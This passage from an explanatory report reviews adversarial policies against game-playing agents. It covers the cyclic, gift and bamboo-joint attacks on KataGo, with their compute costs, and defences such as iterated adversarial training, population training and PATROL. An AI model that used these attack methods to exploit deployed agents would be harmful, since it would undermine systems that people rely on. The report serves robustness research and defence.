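It was still vulnerable to cyclic attacks:

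| Adversary | Visits per move by the transformer program | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic adversary, with no further training | 512 | 2.5% |
| Version trained further against the transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The first result is less impressive in practice but more surprising. Even a few wins by such a weak player suggest that the new program shares a weakness with KataGo, as was the case with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The 78% figure is a measure of how severe the weakness is once an adversary has adapted to the new program. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

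The experiment by Tseng and colleagues shows that a program can have the weakness without a convolutional network. They draw the stronger conclusion that convolutional networks are not the cause. Wu's account of double counting could still be right about KataGo if the transformer makes similar mistakes for another reason. Convolution could also make the problem worse. Tseng and colleagues mention a hybrid of the two designs, built by another team in 2024, that handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but still made mistakes. They also acknowledge that a much deeper transformer or some other design might solve the problem.

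They think self-play is a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against an equally strong opponent with the same way of reasoning may never face moves that expose errors in how it judges a group. The transformer's loss to Li gives this some further support. Li played the Flying Dagger, an opening sequence that had once troubled other Go programs. KataGo had trained on hand-made positions to fix this weakness, but the transformer had not. A different kind of network had apparently learned the same fault from similar training, although one loss is weak evidence.

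The argument that self-play causes the weakness rests mostly on ruling out one other explanation, the network architecture. The transformer experiment changed the network but kept the training method, so it could not measure how much the training method contributes. Testing that would require training two copies of the same network, one by ordinary self-play and one against a more varied population of opponents, until they were equally strong, and then attacking both. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for a superhuman Go program.

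The self-play explanation does not easily fit the hybrid network, which learned by imitating recorded games instead of playing against itself. But some of those games came from convolutional programs, so its training data may have had the same gaps.

Large groups may also be difficult for other kinds of system. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a Go agent based on a language model could recognise atari, the situation in which a group has one liberty left. The test used 1,000 pairs of positions, where a move gave atari in one position but not in the other. The model judged both correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, and was less accurate with larger groups. The tests did not involve rings, and the agent is very different from KataGo, so this is at most a hint that tracking the liberties of a large group is hard for neural networks in general.

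A shortage of examples cannot fully explain KataGo's weakness either. The May 2024 network had trained on ring positions for more than a year, and Tseng and colleagues' cyclic adversary still beat it in most games.

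## Defending by training against known attacks

KataGo misjudges rings partly because they are rare in its training games, so an obvious remedy is to train it on more of them. In this defence, called adversarial training, the developer takes a successful attack, adds games or positions from it to the victim's training, and continues until the victim stops losing. Gleave and colleagues tried this on the robots, and KataGo's developer has done it since December 2022. The retrained victims learned to beat the adversaries they had trained on, but lost to newly trained ones.

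### How to judge a defence

A retrained victim may beat the old adversary only because it now acts differently and avoids the situations that adversary exploited. A real attacker would then train a new adversary, so a fair test does the same while keeping the retrained victim fixed. Even if the new adversary fails, a better one may exist.

Tseng and colleagues propose three measures of a program's robustness, the first of which is human robustness. A program is not human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, taking over some of its decisions without seeing how the game will end, would consistently and intentionally do much better. An observer who knows everything about the game chooses which decisions to hand over, because the person could hardly choose them without already knowing the program's flaws. "Intentionally" excludes accidental protection, such as a beginner's habit of capturing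 stones that are already dead. The definition also needs a specified set of opponents. Otherwise no program could satisfy it, because one could invent an opponent that defeats programs but resigns whenever a person takes over.

The second measure, training-compute robustness, is the least computation that an attacker needs to train a successful adversary:

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\big\{\,C(\pi_\alpha) : \Pr(\pi_\alpha \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p\,\big\}$$

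Here $C(\pi_\alpha)$ is the amount of training the adversary receives, and the adversary may use no more computation per move than the victim $\pi$. Nobody can try every training method, so an experiment gives only an upper limit on the victim's robustness. If an adversary wins 81% of games after 5% as much training as the victim, then at $p = 0.19$ the victim's robustness is at most 5% of its own training. At $p = 0.5$, robustness is never more than 100%, because an attacker could repeat the victim's training and win half the games against it. An attacker with white-box access could copy the weights and get the same result with no training, so Tseng and colleagues concentrate on gray-box attackers.

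The third measure, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly the victim's results against an adversary improve when it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with the victim's improvement against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If a program needs much more search to beat a weak adversary than to beat its own copy, extra search is a poor way to correct the mistakes the adversary exploits.

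### Retraining the robot runner

Gleave and colleagues retrained two versions of the runner from You Shall Not Pass, with the same algorithm and settings they had used for the adversaries. One version trained only against the adversary, and the other trained against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random for each match. Both learned to get past the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%.

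The first version lost the ability to play against the normal blocker because its new training didn't reward that skill. The second version kept most of that ability.

Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on each retrained runner. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, and they also beat the original runner. They again lay on the ground, but they tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without touching it.

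Gleave and colleagues see this as a partial success because the retrained runner seemed to withstand attacks that work by confusing it. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one runner and one further round of attack. They also do not report hiding the new adversaries from the retrained runners, which would have shown how much of the adversaries' effect was physical. If most of it was, the new adversaries are more like unorthodox blockers than like the original adversaries.

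### KataGo trains on rings

KataGo's developer, David Wu, uses a method that takes less compute and does not need an adversary during training. In a small share of its self-play games, KataGo plays both sides from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack is already under way. Because the ring is already on the board and close to being captured, the search is more likely to find the right move, and the network can learn from it. The drawback is that someone who understands the attack has to write the positions.

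According to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from these positions at first. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring, but it is still a small part of the 14% of games that start from custom positions of all kinds.

The project's web page *Early adversarial training* reports that a KataGo network released in May 2023, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original cyclic adversary. The undefended network had lost every game under the same conditions.

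Wang and colleagues then trained the old adversary for another 168 million steps against the May 2023 network. The adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still captured a ring, but this time near the middle of one side of the board rather than in a corner. With 100,000 visits, KataGo lost 7 of 40 games (17.5%). The 95% confidence interval was about 7% to 33%, so deeper search clearly helped, but we can't say precisely how much.

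Tseng and colleagues trained this adversary further to attack the December 2023 network, which had received about three times as much training on rings as the May network. They started against a KataGo network from August 2023 and moved to newer ones as they appeared. The resulting adversary beat the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article by FAR.AI, the non-profit research institute that employed several of the researchers, concludes from these figures that attacks had become harder to carry out but that the defence was incomplete.

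The adversary also built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original adversary's rings varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had stopped many versions of the trap from working, which left the adversary with few that still did.

### The gift attack

For another attack on the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. They hoped that this would lead to a different strategy, and it did. The new adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. Its trick depends on the superko rule against repeating a board position:

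1. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, which lets the adversary capture both. This is the "gift", and KataGo has no good reason to offer it.
2. The adversary captures the two stones.
3. KataGo now needs to capture one stone back. That would restore the position from just before the gift, so the rule forbids it.
4. The adversary uses the delay to make a second eye, and a group that should have died is now safe.

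*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98%. It first offers two stones at move 206, when this is harmless, and repeats the offer several times. After move 263 the adversary has one eye at the top of the board, so another gift there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo makes that gift at move 344. It still seems to be ahead, but at move 366 it makes the same mistake on the left side and loses by 10.5 points.

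KataGo's input marks the moves that the superko rule forbids, so it had the information it needed. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu describes the problem as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, shared by the policy and the value estimate. This explains why more search fixes this problem much more easily than the one with rings. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits.

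The attack matters mainly because it does not involve a ring, so nobody could expect a year of training on cyclic positions to prevent it. The developer had no reason to prepare for it until somebody found it.

### The same defence again, and another ring

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. KataGo also learned faster than before. After the first adversarial positions were added to its training in 2022, the original adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to collapse.

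Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, again starting from the one that had attacked the May 2023 network. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its rings are larger and more oblong than the originals, but the trap is otherwise the same.

The May 2024 network lost more often than the December 2023 network had, despite its extra training. At least part of the difference comes from a better adversary, since the later adversary also beat the December network more often than the adversary trained against that network did. The higher loss rate therefore doesn't show that the extra training made the network weaker.

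Wu thinks KataGo generalises poorly from one kind of ring to another, which would explain why attacks using new kinds keep beating it. He adds that once an adversary can win by exploiting one weakness, nothing in its training pushes it to find a second. Training KataGo on the adversary's games may therefore remove one or two weaknesses and leave the rest.

Every version of KataGo in these experiments falls short of human robustness. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could make the saving move virtually every time. To stop the cyclic attacks, a player only has to capture the adversary's stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring, which is easy because those stones have few liberties. A player can avoid the gift attack by not offering the gift.

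### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Two objections to KataGo's defence are that it devoted well under 1% of its games to the attacks and that it responded to only a few of them. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which robustness had priority over playing strength. They started with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

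1. They froze the latest adversary and trained the victim further. The victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving.
2. They froze the victim and trained the adversary further against it. They stopped when the adversary won most games at a chosen level of search, or when it had used its budget.

Tseng and colleagues aimed for 10% of the victim's training data to come from games with the adversary, because in preliminary tests the victim often lost general playing strength at 20% or more and learned the defence slowly at 5% or less. Reaching 10% of the data required 18% of the games to be against the adversary, since the victim learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary.

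In each round, the victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, at 256 visits per move. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversary played badly by normal standards, and it stayed vulnerable when it searched very little. Later victims also kept their defences against earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to training data that still included the games from all previous rounds.

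The victims improved somewhat against an attack they had not seen in training. Up to the fourth round, each victim did better than the last against the adversary trained on KataGo's December 2023 network, but then the results levelled off. The final victim lost only about 5% of games to that adversary, so training on some rings helps with others to a limited extent.

All nine adversaries used rings, but the details varied. One built a very large group inside the ring, and several later ones built small groups. The adversaries in rounds seven and eight filled the inside with ko fights. The ninth did the same at first, then switched to a small diamond of stones. A person who knows how to defend against one would almost certainly know how to defend against all of them.

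The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The experiment ended before the victim trained against this adversary. The adversary also won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, though it had not trained against that network.

### An attacker who starts afresh

The ninth adversary had an advantage that an outsider would lack, because its predecessors had trained against every earlier version of the victim. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary against only the final version, again starting from the early adversary that lacked the cyclic attack.

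This adversary learned the cyclic attack anyway, in a new form. It leads the victim to build a ring containing several "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, since if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the player can connect on the other. After surrounding the ring, the adversary threatens to split one of the joints. The victim defends the joint as it would in an ordinary game, which lets the adversary capture the whole ring. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones the adversary had left exposed.

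The adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A second adversary, which started from the finished cyclic adversary, won 91% and 5%. It opens the game by passing several times, and nobody has established why. According to the web page *Iterated adversarial training*, changing one of KataGo's settings for when to pass defeats it, but training with the changed setting would probably have produced a different adversary.

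The adversaries used 600 visits per move, so Tseng and colleagues tested whether they beat victims using 512 visits only because they searched more. With just 64 visits, these two adversaries and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of their games against victims using 512. With no search at all, they won 13% to 29%.

The sharp drop in the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits is the best evidence that nine rounds of training helped. The undefended network had lost 97% of games at that search depth, and its adversary had quickly learned to beat deeper search once it found the right strategy. But both new attacks on the final victim stopped improving.

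The ninth adversary's results show that a successful attack exists even when the victim searches deeply, so we cannot conclude that the victim is safe there just because the fresh adversaries failed to find one. They might have found it with more training, since the original adversary also struggled against deep search for most of its training.

The defence also made the network slightly weaker. At 4,096 visits, the undefended network beat the final victim in 66% of games, a gap of about 107 Elo points. Both networks are still clearly superhuman in ordinary play.

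### What each round cost

The table below gives compute in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one V100 processor running for a day. The last column gives the deepest search the victim used while the adversary trained, which roughly indicates how far the attack got.

| Round | Training the victim | Training the adversary | Deepest search by the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 visits |
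| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Attacks also seem to become harder to find from the fourth round onwards, when the adversary needed several times as much training and made less progress.

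Part of that slowdown came from changes to the experiment. During the fourth round, Tseng and colleagues switched on a setting that made the victim choose its moves more carefully in training, and left it on. They also think that an unnecessary stage took up about 420 GPU-days of that round. From the sixth round on, they planned shorter runs because they no longer expected to reach high levels of search. The ninth adversary, which they trained for longer, beat all the earlier victims at high visit counts, including those that had seemed hard to attack. They conclude that the adversaries in rounds five, six and eight had probably got stuck, and that the victims in those rounds were no more robust than the final one.

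In several of the later rounds, the adversary could at best beat a victim that barely searched. This may also have weakened the defence, because a victim learns little from such an adversary. Using a strong adversary in all nine rounds would have tested the method harder, but it would have taken much more compute.

### Does the attacker have the advantage?

The next table compares the main attacks. An adversary's "new" training is the training done after its starting point, and its total also includes the training inherited from earlier adversaries. All compute figures are in V100 GPU-days.

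| Victim | Victim's training | Adversary | Adversary's new training | Adversary's total | Total as a share of victim's | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | 21,681 | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 25,888 | Cyclic | 1,155 | 3,378 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Gift | 1,697 | 1,865 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
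| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Cyclic | 1,098 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | Cyclic, larger ring | 293 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Final victim of nine rounds | 28,296 | Ninth adversary | 1,005 | 7,337 | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Final victim of nine rounds | 28,296 | Fresh, from early version | 1,237 | 1,401 | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
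| Final victim of nine rounds | 28,296 | Fresh, from original cyclic | 211 | 2,434 | 9% | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |

The 10% in the first row is lower than the 14% that Wang and colleagues gave for the same attack because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The figure for the final victim of the nine rounds includes the compute used for the adversaries that its training required.

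Tseng and colleagues argue that these results favour the attacker. Every defended program lost to some new adversary, which usually needed a small fraction of the victim's training. The defender has to remove every weakness because an attacker needs only one. The May 2024 network is a particularly clear example. It had received almost five times as much training on rings as the May 2023 network, yet the new training needed for a successful attack fell from 1,155 GPU-days to 293, less than 1% of what KataGo itself had used. The adversary was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

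However, the same group says in *Beyond the Board* that finding new attacks took more computation than attacking undefended KataGo. For the three successful cyclic attacks on later KataGo networks, this is true only if we count the training their adversaries inherited as well as the new training. That total is more relevant to an attacker starting from nothing, but an attacker who already has an old adversary can reuse it, so the new training alone is then the more relevant figure. These three attacks also won less often at 4,096 visits than the original did.

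Neither figure gives a reliable trend, because each attack is a single training run and the runs differ in their starting points, settings and stopping rules. Tseng and colleagues guess that the cyclic adversary for December 2023 did worse than the one for May 2024 because it went through too many intermediate stages and landed on a narrow strategy that was hard to improve. This kind of luck could easily hide a real increase in how hard the victims are to attack. A better comparison would train several adversaries against each victim, all from the same starting point and with equal budgets.

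GPU-days also don't measure the researchers' own work, which was considerable. For example, early in training the gift adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, and 59% of its games ended that way. The researchers had to score such games as losses, and later as worse than losses, before the adversary stopped doing this. When they increased the victim's search too soon, the adversary's win rate collapsed until they reduced the search again.

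The strongest point in the defender's favour is that known attacks can be blocked with little effort. The summary on *Adversarial policies in Go* calls this quick and easy, and suggests that it might form the basis of a working defence. A developer could in principle train against so many attacks that hardly any weaknesses remained, but this would require a much more efficient way to find attacks. One proposal is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal activations during training instead of searching for real games that make it fail.

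The number of attacks the network would need to train against depends on how many kinds of ring it treats as separate problems, which nobody knows. Results on smaller boards suggest that defending is easier when there are fewer possible positions. The tricks used by the gift adversary and the ninth adversary work only on boards of at least 11 by 11, and the bamboo-joint attack needs 15 by 15. On the smallest boards, the adversaries' wins look like ordinary games of Go. This evidence is limited because more than half of the adversaries' training games were on full-sized boards, and more practice on small ones might have revealed other attacks.

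The advantage in practice also depends on who finds the attack first. Wu could repair KataGo within months because the researchers told him about the attack. An attacker who kept a new adversary secret could use it until somebody noticed, and even a published fix doesn't protect people still running an old network.

### Have newer networks been tested?

Tseng and colleagues chose to attack the May 2024 network, the strongest of KataGo's older design, which has 18 blocks of layers. KataGo had begun releasing a larger 28-block design that month, and it was stronger by the time of the attack, but attacking it would have required the researchers to adapt their software to a newer version of the program.

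KataGo has since improved a good deal. Its training website lists a stronger 28-block network from March 2026 and a larger 40-block one from April 2026. By August 2026 KataGo had also released transformer networks, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. No one seems to have published an attack, successful or failed, on any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026.

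The new networks' ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, none of which plays to set a trap, so they can't settle the question. The change to transformers doesn't settle it either, since the transformer program that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to cyclic attacks, although it was smaller and had never trained on rings.

More training on cyclic positions may have helped. The latest network on the site has trained on about 5.9 billion samples, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network. If the share of cyclic positions has stayed the same, it has seen more than twice as many of them. But the December 2023 network had seen about three times as many as the May 2023 network, and new adversaries still beat it. The 2024 evidence therefore gives no good reason to assume the current networks are safe, and only a newly trained adversary could show whether they are.

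## Defending by training for the worst opponent: populations, equilibria and guarantees

KataGo's developer can train it on every known attack, but the next adversary may use a new one. An alternative is to make the victim hard for any opponent to exploit. If the best response to a policy gains little against it, no other opponent can gain more, including those nobody has trained yet.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

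In a two-player zero-sum game, the victim's worst case is best when it plays an equilibrium policy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, build a defence on this fact. If $\pi_\nu^*$ and $\pi_\alpha^*$ are the victim's and the adversary's policies at an equilibrium, then for all other policies $\pi_\nu$ and $\pi_\alpha$

$$v_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha^*) \;\le\; v_\nu(\pi_\nu^*, \pi_\alpha^*) \;\le\; v_\nu(\pi_\nu^*, \pi_\alpha)$$

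where $v_\nu$ is the victim's average payoff. The middle term is the value of the game. The inequality on the right provides the protection. At an equilibrium, the adversary cannot raise its own payoff by changing its policy. Its gain is the victim's loss, so it cannot lower the victim's payoff either. This holds for every $\pi_\alpha$, so the developer doesn't need to guess what the attack will look like.

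The guaranteed payoff can still be low, because some games favour one side. In You Shall Not Pass, one of the two policies that Guo and colleagues trained won only 24% of its matches against the other. Even if the pair were an exact equilibrium, that policy would guarantee only a 24% win rate.

The argument fails when the game is not zero-sum. Suppose two robots each choose left or right, and both score a point if they choose the same side. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, since neither robot gains by changing alone. But an attacker who takes over one robot can make it choose right. Both robots then score nothing, and the attacker doesn't care about the hijacked robot's score. The victim can guarantee itself at most half a point on average, by choosing at random. But then it also averages only half a point with an honest partner, when it could have had a full one.

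Equilibria also protect the victim less in games with three or more players. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its policy alone, but two opponents who change their policies together may still be able to hurt the victim.

### Training against a population

Ordinary self-play may never reach an equilibrium, partly because each agent faces so few kinds of opponent. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead builds up a set of policies for each player:

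1. Start with one or a few policies for each player.
2. Play every policy against every opposing policy and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each player picks a policy, and compute its equilibrium. This gives each policy a probability.
4. Train a new policy for each player as a best response to the opponent's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the sets and return to step 2.

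In rock-paper-scissors, if the set contains only rock, the best response is paper. Once paper is added, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so scissors is added next. With all three in the set, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no strategy beats it. Self-play against only the latest version would have kept cycling through the three moves.

Step 4 is essentially an adversarial policy attack on a fixed mixture. If neither player can gain by switching to an exact best response, the two mixtures are an equilibrium. But reinforcement learning only approximates the best response, so the process may stop because training missed a good adversary. The guarantee also applies to the mixture as a whole, so the developer has to keep all the policies and draw one from the mixture for each match.

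DeepMind trained AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program it published in 2019, in a league of agents with different goals. The main agents trained against themselves and against earlier members of the league, playing more matches against the ones that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. Saved copies of the exploiters stayed in the league, so the main agents had to keep beating them.

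An exploiter is similar to an adversarial policy, but DeepMind started its exploiters from networks that imitated human players. This may have kept them from finding the strange strategies that an adversary can find when it starts from random weights. AlphaStar reached the top rank on the public server, but that rank is based on games against people. Nobody seems to have published an attack on the final agents by a newly trained adversary.

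Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, did run such a test, with a simpler kind of population and much simpler games. They trained one agent, the protagonist, against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between the opponents and the protagonist, and every agent received 25 million time steps, so the total was $n+1$ times the protagonist's training. They then froze the protagonist and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps.

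In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. The average adversary learned to outscore protagonists trained by self-play in fewer than 15 million steps, although some protagonists were much harder to beat than others. Training protagonists against populations of 20 to 80 opponents slowed the attack. With 80 opponents, the adversary needed almost twice as many steps as against self-play.

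That is a small gain for 81 times as much training. When the adversaries trained for longer, they eventually beat the population-trained victims on average, but their average results against self-play victims got worse. Czempin and Gleave attribute the decline to instability in the adversaries' training. A real attacker would keep the best version of the adversary, so the decline is not good evidence that self-play is safer in the long run.

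In the second game, Simple Push, the defender knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the aggressor has to work it out. The basic attack failed until Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other messages. The messages had no effect on the game, and a perfect player would ignore them. With 50 possible messages, an adversary in the defender's role earned almost twice as much reward against a self-play aggressor as the normal defender did.

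Here a population of just two opponents was enough to prevent most of the damage, though it took three times as much computation as self-play. An adversary needed at least as much training as the victim to do better than the victim's training opponents, and with twice as much it did only slightly better. Larger populations did not help. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the necessary size depends on how many broad strategies a game offers, and Simple Push has only a handful. Alternatively, they suggest that even slightly more varied opponents may be enough to overcome the weakness that the messages introduced.

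Nobody knows how this would scale to Go. Training even two full-length opponents alongside KataGo would triple its training compute, and two might be far too few. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra compute can still be worthwhile if the attacker has few resources or the developer limits how many games outsiders can play.

### Approaching an equilibrium through regularisation

DeepNash, which DeepMind published in 2022, learned the board game Stratego without keeping a population. Stratego players cannot see the identities of their opponent's pieces, so a good player has to be unpredictable. The method, regularised Nash dynamics, changes each player's reward so that it depends on how far both players depart from a pair of reference policies:

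$$\tilde r_i = r_i - \eta\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a_i)} + \eta\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{ref}}(a_{-i})}$$

Here $i$ is the player, $-i$ is its opponent, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and its opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. The penalty stops the two policies from cycling, and they converge to an equilibrium of the changed game. That equilibrium becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In the idealised version, the successive equilibria approach an equilibrium of the original game.

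DeepNash replaces the exact calculation with a neural network and a finite number of updates, so the proof doesn't cover the finished program. DeepMind tested it against earlier programs and expert human players, and it won most of its games against both. These results measure its strength against opponents that weren't trained to exploit it. KataGo also had an excellent record before anyone trained an adversary against it. No one seems to have published a comparable attack on DeepNash.

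### Training the attacker faster than the victim

Liu and colleagues design a defence with a proof against their limited attacker, who controls the opponent with probability $\epsilon_\pi$ at each step. The defender looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi_\nu}\;\min_{\tilde\pi_\alpha}\; V\big(\pi_\nu,\;(1-\epsilon_\pi)\hat\pi_\alpha + \epsilon_\pi\tilde\pi_\alpha\big)$$

where $V$ is the victim's expected return, $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ is the attacker's policy and $\hat\pi_\alpha$ is the opponent's normal one. The limit on the attacker makes a large difference in cooperative games. In the example of the two robots, suppose the partner normally chooses left and the attacker controls it 20% of the time. A victim that always chooses left earns at least 0.8 and gets the full point when there is no attack. It has to start choosing at random only if the attacker controls more than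 half of the partner's moves.

Liu and colleagues point out that a victim and an adversary that learn at the same speed may never converge, because each keeps adapting to the other's last change. In their first algorithm, the adversary computes a full best response before every small update to the victim, so that the victim doesn't train against an outdated opponent. Computing a best response at every step takes too much computation in most games, so their second algorithm updates both agents together but gives the adversary a much higher learning rate.

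They prove that the victim's worst-case return, averaged over training, comes within any chosen margin $\delta$ of the best achievable. The number of updates needed grows only polynomially with $1/\delta$, the number of states and actions, and the effective length of the game. The proof covers attackers with either full or partial control.

The theorem assumes that each policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. A neural network shares its weights between states, so improving its behaviour in one state can worsen it in another. A bound that grows polynomially with the number of states is also of little practical use in a game with as many states as Go. For the second algorithm, halving $\delta$ requires a victim learning rate 256 times lower.

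Another assumption limits the ratio of how often play visits a state to how often training starts there. If every game starts from the same position, as in Go, this ratio is infinite for every later position, and the bound becomes useless. Starting some training games from other positions would help, but those positions would have to include the ones that matter against the strongest attack.

In Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, Liu and colleagues could compute the victim's exploitability exactly. The version with a full best response produced the least exploitable victim, and the two-speed version came close when the adversary learned fast enough relative to the victim. Training both at the same speed left the victim more exploitable.

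They also tested the second algorithm on RoboSumo, another simulated wrestling game. They froze the trained victims and used PPO to train new adversaries at three levels of control, including full control. The adversaries did worse against the victim trained at two speeds than against victims trained by same-speed adversarial training, self-play, or fictitious play, in which an agent learns against the average of earlier opponents. This is a fair test of whether the defence works against adversaries other than the one it trained with, but it used only one attack algorithm and one family of games.

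### PATROL

In PATROL, Guo and colleagues try to find an equilibrium with a small population on each side. Each training round has three steps:

1. For every policy, find the strongest opponent in the opposing population.
2. Train the policy against that opponent for a while with PPO, keeping the opponent fixed.
3. Update a network that estimates how well each pair of policies does.

At the end, all the policies play each other, and the developer keeps the strongest one for each side. The experiments used only two policies per side.

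According to the theorem, the resulting pair converges to an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its policy. Here $\epsilon$ is the error in the estimated values, and halving it takes about four times as many training games. The theorem assumes a limited learning rate and a smooth value function, but the function need not have the simple shape that guarantees an equilibrium in easier problems.

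The practical algorithm may fall well short of this. Its "strongest opponent" is only the stronger of two candidates. In rock-paper-scissors, if every policy in the population always plays rock, none can beat another, yet an opponent that always plays paper beats them all. The algorithm then depends on PPO to discover paper. PPO can do this easily, but in Go the missing strategy might be as unusual as the cyclic attack. In the argument that motivates the algorithm, progress is also measured against the current round's opponents, and a stronger opponent in the next round could undo that progress. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not apply to turn-based games such as Go.

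They first tried PATROL on seven toy games with known equilibria, and it reached the equilibrium in all of them. One of these results is doubtful. In that game, the first player chooses $x$ to minimise $x^3 - 9x^2 - 2x^3y^2$ and the second chooses $y$ to maximise it, with both numbers between −50 and 50. The stated equilibrium is $x=6$, $y=0$, which gives −108. But the first player could lower the value to −147,500 by switching to $x=-50$, so this solution is stable only against small changes in strategy. The printed range may be wrong, since another game's stated equilibrium lies outside that game's printed range. If the range is right, PATROL found a local equilibrium, which an opponent with a very different strategy can still exploit.

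The more relevant experiments used the four robot games, Pong and StarCraft II. Guo and colleagues trained new adversaries against the frozen victims, using both the basic attack and Wu and colleagues' version. The adversaries generally won less often against PATROL's victims than against victims from three kinds of self-play, except in Sumo Ants, where the attacks had little success against any victim. On average, the new adversaries also did worse against PATROL's victims than the opponents those victims had trained with did, and according to Guo and colleagues, the new adversaries no longer behaved strangely.

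PATROL's agents also played better in normal matches. In Kick and Defend, for example, one of the released opponents won 12% of matches against PATROL's agent and 52% against the self-play agent. This suggests that equilibrium training need not weaken agents in normal matches, although it takes more computation.

Guo and colleagues take the failed attacks to confirm their guarantee, but attackers as determined as those who produced the cyclic adversary might still succeed.

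*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) independently tested PATROL in a StarCraft II battle between two marines, with bystanders as the adversaries. It also tested CAMP, a defence against attackers who manipulate the victim's environment.

| Victim | Wins without attack | Wins under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 4% |
| CAMP | 100% | 6% |
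| PATROL | 98% | 82% |
| PATROL, after the attacker changed the number of adversaries and retrained them | 98% | 38% |

PATROL did much better than no defence even in the last row. The drop from 82% to 38% shows that the defence was fitted partly to the expected attack. However, the attacker changed the number of adversaries and retrained them at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the damage each change caused. The battle also involves three parties, so PATROL's theorem doesn't cover it.

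In a harder battle from the same paper, retraining the victims against a fixed set of adversaries raised their win rate under attack from 0 to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL's victim kept nearly all its normal performance, though in an easier battle.

### Teams that may contain a hostile member

A team is easy to sabotage if its agents trust everybody, but they cooperate badly if they treat every teammate as a possible traitor. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains agents to work out which teammates to trust. "Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for a component that may do anything, when the others don't know which component it is.

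At the start of each episode, chance gives every agent a type, either cooperative or hostile. The types are hidden and stay fixed until the end. Each agent keeps a belief about them and updates it from what it has seen. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 25% chance that a particular teammate is hostile. The teammate then leaves the battle, which a hostile agent would do 80% of the time and a cooperative one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is hostile rises to

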